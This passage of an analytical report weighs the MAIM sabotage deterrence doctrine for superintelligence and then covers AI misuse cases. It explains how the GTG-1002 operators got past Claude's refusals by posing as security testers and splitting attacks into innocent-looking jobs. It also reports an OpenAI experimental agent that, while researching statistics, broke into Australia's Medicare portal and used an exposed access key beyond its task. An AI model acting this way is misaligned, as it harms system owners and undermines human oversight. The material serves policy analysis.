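The last step in the argument is that such threats would be realistic. Training the most capable models requires billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take money and time that a country in a race would rather spend on research. A government planning a bid for dominance should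 therefore expect sabotage, and if it thinks the sabotage would work, it has little reason to begin.

AI data centres are easy to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic draws an estimated 751 megawatts at a known address. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost service. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a superintelligence project, so the attacks are evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but not that threatening them would change anyone's research plans.

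### From espionage to strikes

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. Governments would begin with espionage to learn what a rival was doing. They would then move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough.

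*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways to keep sabotage from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which activities they could not accept. They would build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country should avoid fortifying its projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Later, governments might agree to inspect each other's data centres and check where advanced chips are.

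### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a forecast that great powers will threaten sabotage whatever anybody advises. It is also a recommendation that they organize these threats and use them to buy time. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the two separately. For simplicity he makes the United States the leader and China the state that threatens sabotage. The forecast then depends on three claims, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true:

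- China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

Delaney gives several reasons for doubt. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might notice the danger too late. Even a superintelligent system might fail to disable all of China's nuclear missiles, which would leave China with a deterrent. China might also prefer to follow closely behind, stealing models if necessary, because that carries less risk of war. And the United States might not believe a Chinese threat, since Beijing has issued many "final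 warnings" without acting on them.

Delaney's calculation probably leaves out some of the ways MAIM could work. The second claim requires actual attacks, but deterrence is most successful when the leader expects sabotage and never starts racing. He recognizes this possibility but does not give it a separate probability. Still, a six-month delay is a modest result for a policy that risks war between nuclear powers.

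Someone could accept the forecast and still reject the recommendation. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. People who think safety research needs another decade may tolerate a considerable risk of conflict to get it, but those who expect the research to succeed anyway have much less reason to.

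The defence of the recommendation also depends on the forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence, and that their measures would only make those dangers more manageable. This is a good reply if states are going to attack each other's projects anyway. But if the chance of that is closer to one in four, announcing a doctrine of sabotage might create a danger that would not otherwise have arisen.

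### How reliable sabotage would have to be

Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 100. Let d be the chance that sabotage stops the attempt. The attempt is then worth, on average,

(1 − d) × 1,000 − 100.

The threat deters the state only if d, the chance that sabotage succeeds, is above 90 per cent, because the state's expected net gain from its attempt is negative only above that level. At 80 per cent, the expected net gain is still 100.

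The threshold depends on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | Over 90% |
| Success is worth 10,000 | Over 99% |
| Trying also brings a certain penalty of 300 | Over 60% |
| Protecting the project raises its cost to 300 | Over 70% |
| Leaders think one success in three would end in a loss of control costing 1,000 | Over 70% |

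The basic threshold is so high because a state whose project fails loses only what it spent. A state threatened with attack might as well go ahead with its AI programme, because giving it up would be nearly as great a loss as being attacked, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND.

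The state can also try more than once. If sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping all five of five separate attempts is about 59 per cent. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project in any case. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. Developers watch their systems closely during training and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably reached only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the strategy games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, but both kept going at a slower pace. The essay acknowledges that this is thin evidence, since players do not face the real costs of continuing.

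MIRI classes sabotage of an AI project as deterrence by denial. Because delay alone may not deter a highly motivated state, MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on its threats against targets unrelated to AI, which are deterrence by punishment. In the table, adding a penalty of 300 that is certain to be imposed lowers the threshold from 90 to 60 per cent. But these threats are more likely to start a war than threats to sabotage the AI project, and they can't be defended on the grounds that MAIM only stops a dangerous activity.

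Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it might choose a slower and safer path to avoid provoking an attack. Protection raises the cost of the rival's project, but it also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. In the fourth row of the table, a state spends an extra 200 to cut the chance of sabotage from 90 to 60 per cent, which makes its project worthwhile again.

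MIRI also acknowledges, in MAIM's favour, that governments often dislike gambles, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even if the average outcome looked favourable. The last row of the table suggests another way to lower the threshold, which is to convince leaders that superintelligence would be hard to control. That requires evidence and persuasion rather than a threat, and leaders who were convinced would also be more willing to sign an agreement.

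### Seeing what a rival is doing

Threatening sabotage works only if states can see how far a rival has got. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that spies would concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres, though new algorithms and ways of using data may matter just as much. He cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025 with a capable model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and the agencies would have many laboratories to watch at once.

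A spy who learns how far a rival's project has progressed may also learn how to copy it. The rival cannot tell whether the spy's government wants to enforce restraint or catch up, and has good reason to suspect both. It would probably respond with more secrecy, or with false information that understates its progress.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If the United States missed a breakthrough, China might gain the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. If the United States mistook chips meant for an ordinary cloud service for a superintelligence project, it might attack for no reason. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and analysts correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the rest. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so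 about two alarms in three would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be just as dangerous without MAIM. To improve visibility, they would have states demand inspections, using the threat of sabotage as leverage. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish forbidden activity until it can see that activity, yet under MAIM it needs the threat to get inspections. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as other data centres, but that would be blackmail over conduct that may be harmless.

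Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM would not create the uncertainty, but it would make a wrong guess more dangerous. A government that only watches its rival can correct a mistaken estimate the following year. Once it has publicly promised to attack when it sees certain signs, it would risk its reputation by holding back, and officials who doubted the evidence would have to argue for breaking the promise.

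### Where to draw the line

MIRI tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. Nobody should be able to take the unwanted action without crossing it, others should be able to monitor it, and the state that draws it should be able to explain it clearly. The other four require that the threatening state can carry out its threat, that it would be willing to, that the threatened harm outweighs the gain, and that the other side considers harms and benefits.

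Hendrycks has proposed full automation of AI research as a red line, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. Companies can approach this line gradually, even though it sounds distinct. Each new model does a little more of the work, so a rival may never be able to point to a day when the line was crossed. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Schelling identified it as a problem with threats that have no natural stopping place. A better general-purpose programming model may also be better at AI research, even if nobody built it for that, and developers often learn how capable a model is only after training it.

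The line would also come very late. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, thinks a recursion might be over before rivals could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Whether this red line is usable depends on how long the recursion takes. Suppose intelligence agencies need two months to be confident that one is under way, and a government needs two more to decide on a response and try the milder steps on the ladder. If the recursion takes a year, the government has eight months left for negotiation or stronger measures. If it takes three months, the rival finishes before the government has tried anything serious. A government that feared a fast recursion would have to skip the early steps, which are meant to give the rival a chance to back down.

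Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, took the opposite view of the timing in early 2026. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects many small advances, uneven across fields, instead of a sudden leap. Discoveries would still need testing, and products would still have to be manufactured. This would give rivals more time but remove any obvious moment to attack. The red line would be useless if progress were so fast that nobody could react in time, or so slow that nobody could tell when it had been crossed. MAIM works best between these extremes, when progress is slow enough for rivals to see but fast enough to frighten them.

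Hendrycks and Khoja deny that a precise line is necessary. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have never said how destructive, yet no one has blacked out the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft, which approach NATO territory more cautiously because they might be shot down, even though no one has published the exact conditions. But the victim would notice either of these acts at once. With automated research, it would be unclear what a state was doing, as well as how its rival would respond.

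MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other countries can see these more easily, and a violation would leave them years rather than weeks to respond. But such a line would prohibit far more, including useful and harmless AI. States would lose more by complying, so they would need to face a stronger threat or believe more strongly that the danger was real.

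### Escalation and the claim that norms will adapt

Rehman and colleagues worried more about what would happen if states tried to carry out their threats. In Mazarr's later summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so neither can credibly threaten to halt the other's progress by force. If leaders believed such threats anyway, they would study each other's research with near paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous signs. A state might also rush to finish its project before anyone could stop it.

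A state considering sabotage has to weigh this risk against the danger it wants to avoid. Suppose a rival's success would do it 1,000 units of harm, a nuclear war would do it 10,000, and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of preventing the rival's success. Sabotage then prevents 900 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 9 percentage points. If two alarms in three are false, the limit drops to about 3 points. Stronger attacks are more likely to stop a project but also to start a war, so there may be no attack that is both effective enough to deter the rival and safe enough for the attacker to use.

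Some critics doubt that mutual restraint could be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Nobody gains from a nuclear war, but superintelligence might bring almost unlimited wealth and power. If that prize is infinite, even a tiny chance of winning it outweighs any loss, and states will always race. This argument goes too far, since it would also justify a government spending its entire budget on AI. If the prize is finite, the outcome depends on how well sabotage works. In the first example, with a 95 per cent chance of sabotage, racing loses 50 on average, so two states that are holding back have no reason to change.

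Arnold describes another source of instability. Each side might fear that the other will attack as it gets close to superintelligence, and so attack first. But sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little to stop it from retaliating against the attacker's, because its missiles and hackers are elsewhere. Striking first is most tempting when it would disarm the enemy, so the temptation would be a serious danger here only if the attacker also targeted the rival's armed forces, or expected that delaying the rival's project would be decisive by itself.

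Kluth's September 2026 newspaper commentary, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI race to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Kluth draws on Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. Neither driver wants a crash, but each can make one more likely and hope the other gives way. The same would be true of the upper steps of MAIM's ladder, where a strike on a data centre would frighten the other side mainly because nobody could be sure what would follow.

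The RAND critics also object that threatening a rival's AI research is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They concede that few people now see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expect that "norms will adapt to strategic realities". They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, yet governments accepted it within a few decades.

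This is a fair warning against assuming that attitudes are fixed, and some evidence supports it. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but few governments protested when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. However, neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the same is true of Iran, whose nuclear programme Hendrycks and Khoja use as their comparison. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and it decided against attacking China's in the 1960s. Attacking AI projects in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, for which there is no such precedent.

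The law would have to change too. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers who would allow a state to act earlier usually require an attack to be imminent. A company training a model in its own country would be hard to fit under either rule. Governments could come to accept a broader rule, but if they did so only after the first strikes, those strikes would have set the precedent, and the country they hit would have had no warning that others considered its research an act of war.

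Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have made MAIM its policy. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither side seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expected gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Lonergan treats the proposal as an example of hype about military AI. The idea has nonetheless reached people with experience in government. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States could do if China were about to become the first to develop AI that matched human intelligence. Writing as an outside analyst, Stokes includes sabotage and cyberattacks among the options, with air strikes as the last and most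 dangerous.

If Mazarr is right, MAIM is not yet even a red line, because no state has declared it. A threat made only in think-tank papers can still influence planning, since a cautious government might worry that its rival would act on them. But it cannot have the effect that Hendrycks and his colleagues want from clear communication, because that requires a government to say what it will not tolerate.

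### Acquiescence, agreement and coercion

A government that learns its rival is a year or two from superintelligence could also do nothing, or negotiate before the rival uses the system. Great powers have sometimes accepted serious losses without a major war. Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power in the twentieth century, the United States let the Soviet Union acquire nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leadership allowed its own state to break up in 1991. But none of these governments believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control over everyone else, and a government that did would probably find it much harder to acquiesce.

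An agreement made before deployment would specify which safety tests a system must pass and what its owner may use it for. The parties could easily approve medical research, but not weapons research. They might monitor large data centres and give advance notice of major training runs. The hard part would be making a promise that lasted after one side had become far more powerful, because the other side could then no longer enforce it.

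In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this difficulty by asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but a country with overwhelming power might no longer care what others thought of it. Its intentions could also change if voters chose new leaders or power changed the existing ones. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make breaking the promise difficult or impossible, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the AI system's instructions. A rival would need a way to check that the instructions were there and that nobody could remove them.

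They are more hopeful about cases where the rival is uncertain. China might doubt that AI could ever give the United States such an advantage, or think the advantage would be temporary. A modest reassurance might then be enough to keep China from attacking. In Delaney's terms, reassurance makes China less likely to expect to lose almost all its power, and without that expectation it has little reason to risk war.

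Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also protect and spread out its own facilities, watch the other closely, and invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr considers this approach closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is. In his view, nuclear weapons kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also relies on more resilient AI facilities to discourage conflict.

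This is the sharpest practical disagreement between the two camps, because MAIM requires the facilities to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might even oppose the strongest protection against hackers, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and would not need to use missiles. That would make it easier for foreign spies to steal a model, which conflicts with one of the main aims of *Superintelligence Strategy*, limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. A rival that feared total defeat might attack before the protective work was finished.

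The safer approach therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence would allow one country to dominate the rest. If it would not, both sides can protect their projects and wait, and a doctrine of sabotage adds danger for no benefit. If it would, China might think it had limited time to act before a well-protected American project succeeded, and Mazarr's promises would have to be more convincing than Patell and Guest think a promise can easily be.

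Coercion and agreement can also work together. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to verified limits, because states will not readily accept inspections without a strong reason, and will not trust a halt unless someone can stop a state that cheats. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gives this view some support. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections after years of sanctions, sabotage and threats of military action, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying. The United States still withdrew in 2018, after a change of president, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

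## A state's misuse of a commercial model: the espionage campaign of 2025

Sabotage of a superintelligence project is still hypothetical, but a state has apparently already used a rival country's AI for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned victims, but no government appears to have punished anyone for the campaign.

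### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

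The operators entered each target into a program they had written, which divided the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. One copy might look for weaknesses in a network while another tested stolen passwords. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by assigning jobs that each looked legitimate on their own.

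Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. In a shorter summary with the same title, it estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. People still approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take, so a rule that a person must authorize cyberattacks would not have forbidden this one.

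The percentage measures how much work Claude did, but people did some of the most difficult work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the program that ran the attacks. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so somebody had to check its findings. Still, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one operator. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

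Graham also testified that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Victims often take months to notice an attack. A developer can notice it sooner because the hackers' instructions pass through its own computers, but nobody knows how many similar campaigns Anthropic has missed.

### The evidence against China

Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic's report did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name any of their targets. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fitted the interests of the Ministry of State Security. He also said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends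 off and seemed to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. These hours are weak evidence, because anyone can imitate them. The overlap with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic's report did not describe it, and Klein said there was more he could not disclose.

Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

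China denies most such accusations, but this time several Western security experts also criticized the evidence. The researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that the report contained no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these are traces, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from, that other organizations can look for in their own networks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the affair "a marketing stunt".

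Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them privately helps the recipients protect themselves but does not let anyone else judge the attribution. Mandiant, by contrast, had published its evidence against the Chinese military in 2013.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the story. A model that can do the work of ten hackers is an impressive product, and Graham used his testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. The company at first overstated the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. None of this is a good reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign, since it told affected organizations and the authorities, who could have contradicted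 it, and Graham repeated the account under oath.

The link to the Chinese government is less certain than the campaign itself. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. If she is right, Anthropic's disclosure gave them the attention they wanted. An article on Lawfare points to a simpler explanation: AI offers speed and scale to hackers who do not much mind being noticed.

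### Who punished whom

Anthropic's usage policy was the rule that GTG-1002 most clearly broke. The 2015 accord between the United States and China did not prohibit most spying, so it may not have covered this campaign.

Fox Business noted in November 2025 that independent agencies had not confirmed Anthropic's attribution. No government appears to have publicly confirmed it since, or to have imposed sanctions or brought charges over the campaign. Andrew Ogles, the Republican who chaired the congressional subcommittee hearing, treated China's involvement as established, but a subcommittee cannot speak for the government or sanction anyone.

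The US government has acted publicly against other Chinese hackers. The Treasury sanctioned the company Sichuan Juxinhe over its alleged ties to Salt Typhoon, a group accused of breaking into telephone networks. China's state-run Global Times (2025) acknowledged the sanctions but disputed the charge. On 26 August 2026, the FBI, NSA and CNMF issued an advisory, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and the Justice Department seized internet domains in the same case.

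The government also made a mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, describes how the department listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among QTFY's victims, then changed the wording to "targets" because its affidavit did not support the stronger claim. But that announcement could at least be compared with a sworn document containing specific allegations.

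The US government has also been more outspoken about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. In April 2026 it accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That summer it threatened investigations and sanctions, and China's commerce ministry responded in a statement (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September the FBI and two other agencies named four Chinese developers and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Beijing called the accusations unfounded, according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026).

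Several things could explain the difference. Distillation costs American companies money and narrows their lead over China, whereas the United States spies on foreign governments and has little wish to outlaw spying. Graham described GTG-1002's targets as foreign governments and global companies, so the United States may not have been the main victim. Officials may also have evidence they prefer to keep secret. Charges over NotPetya took more than three years, so eleven months of silence about GTG-1002 does not rule out charges there.

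Anthropic responded much more quickly. Over ten days it closed accounts as it found them, alerted affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published its report about two months after detecting the campaign. The response interrupted the hackers' work but probably did not set them back much. They may also have kept some of what they gained, since closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams.

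### What a developer can deny

A company can refuse service to attackers, which is deterrence by denial. It cannot impose sanctions, and American law generally forbids it to hack its attackers in return. Graham estimates that an operator who loses Claude needs ten people to do the same work. Refusing service should therefore deter criminals more than governments, because a state can find those people but a small criminal gang often can't.

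A developer that wants to refuse service has to know who its customers are. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025, the month it caught GTG-1002, it extended the ban to foreign companies under majority Chinese ownership. Such bans are fairly easy to evade. In a separate case of alleged distillation, the Chinese developer Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan, according to The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026). Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which would hardly stand out, and hackers could hide in the same way.

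Stricter identity checks would make false accounts harder to create, but they would not stop a hacker who steals a real customer's credentials. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole an API key, a code that lets software use an AI model on a customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Monitoring customers' behaviour can catch some people whom identity checks miss. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, or about 16 a week. GTG-1002 got past the safeguards on individual requests, but its sustained activity eventually exposed it. Speed is one of the main benefits of using AI for hacking, but it also attracts attention. Hackers can slow down, which loses part of that benefit, or spread their work over many accounts, which takes money and effort.

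But even heavy traffic can continue for months. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

Developers can also reserve their strongest hacking capabilities for approved defenders and block requests to use them from everyone else. Anthropic's report on the period from December 2025 to August 2026 describes hackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the company found no malicious hacking on the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic believes safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging, but the report could not include misuse that the company failed to notice.

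A ban by one developer does little if the hackers can switch to another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. A competitor could use a warning to block the same people or recognize the same methods. In its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic mentions telling industry partners but does not mention the Forum. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels between AI companies and the government, like those in critical infrastructure sectors, which suggests he found the existing ones inadequate.

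States have kept trying to misuse commercial models. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A group it linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI rewrite its malware whenever security products detected it. Someone Anthropic associated with the Chinese defence industry used Claude to draft plans for a naval weapon, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic says it caught China using Claude to develop an anti-torpedo weapon*. Anthropic publishes only notable cases that it caught, so its reports cannot show how many would-be attackers gave up or went elsewhere.

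### How long refusal protects anyone

Hackers who lose access to Claude can download an open-weight model, which no company can monitor or withdraw. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

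AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. The longer tests require a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. On one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when released. That puts V4-Pro more than seven months behind on this test, outside AISI's headline range.

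The longer tests are closer to what GTG-1002 did. Opus 4.5 came out two months after Anthropic caught the group, so it was probably at least as capable as the models the group had used. If so, anyone could download a rough substitute for those models once GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026. By refusing service, Anthropic would then have kept that level of capability from the hackers for nine months at most, or less if they found another supplier. Klein thought the program that directed the attacks was the hardest part to build, but according to Anthropic, publicly available tools such as PentAGI now do much of the same job.

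AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told the congressional hearing that organizations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks. The four-month gap is ample by that standard, but organizations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws, and a longer gap would not help those that never install the fix.

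In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its results are not a forecast. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in danger. Anthropic said in 2025 that AI's hacking capabilities had doubled in six months. At that rate, a model four months behind would have about 63 per cent of the leading models' capability, and one seven months behind about 45 per cent.

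The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so both kinds of model might do worse against a well-protected company. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of the simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The tests covered only hacking, and the gap between the two kinds of model may be quite different for help with biological weapons.

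Attackers who switch to open-weight models also become harder to identify. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no record with a developer, so investigators have to rely on what they find in victims' networks. That evidence is becoming harder to interpret. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that used AI to improve its malware. Uren expects such methods to make it much harder to recognize groups by their habits. Anthropic no longer treats the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

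## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026: harm without intent

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026. No person had chosen the site as a target, unlike the targets of the 2025 campaign that misused Claude. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as web access, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This one ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the agent's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics.

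### The Medicare portal

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals for Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had to investigate the breach and secure the portal, but there is no sign that any patient was harmed.

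OpenAI's models had also visited the sites of three other Australian agencies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling these visits "entirely normal". But a few days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from a Victorian health agency, and that it could not tell whether the statistics were meant to be public.

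OpenAI found the Medicare breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing old training and test runs. It took another 30 days to tell Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email of 10 September, 84 days after the breach, went to a public inbox for reports of security flaws. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

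The government was slow too. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. The 1986 nuclear accident convention requires governments to have a contact point available at all hours, but no such arrangement existed for AI incidents. OpenAI could still have telephoned the government. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

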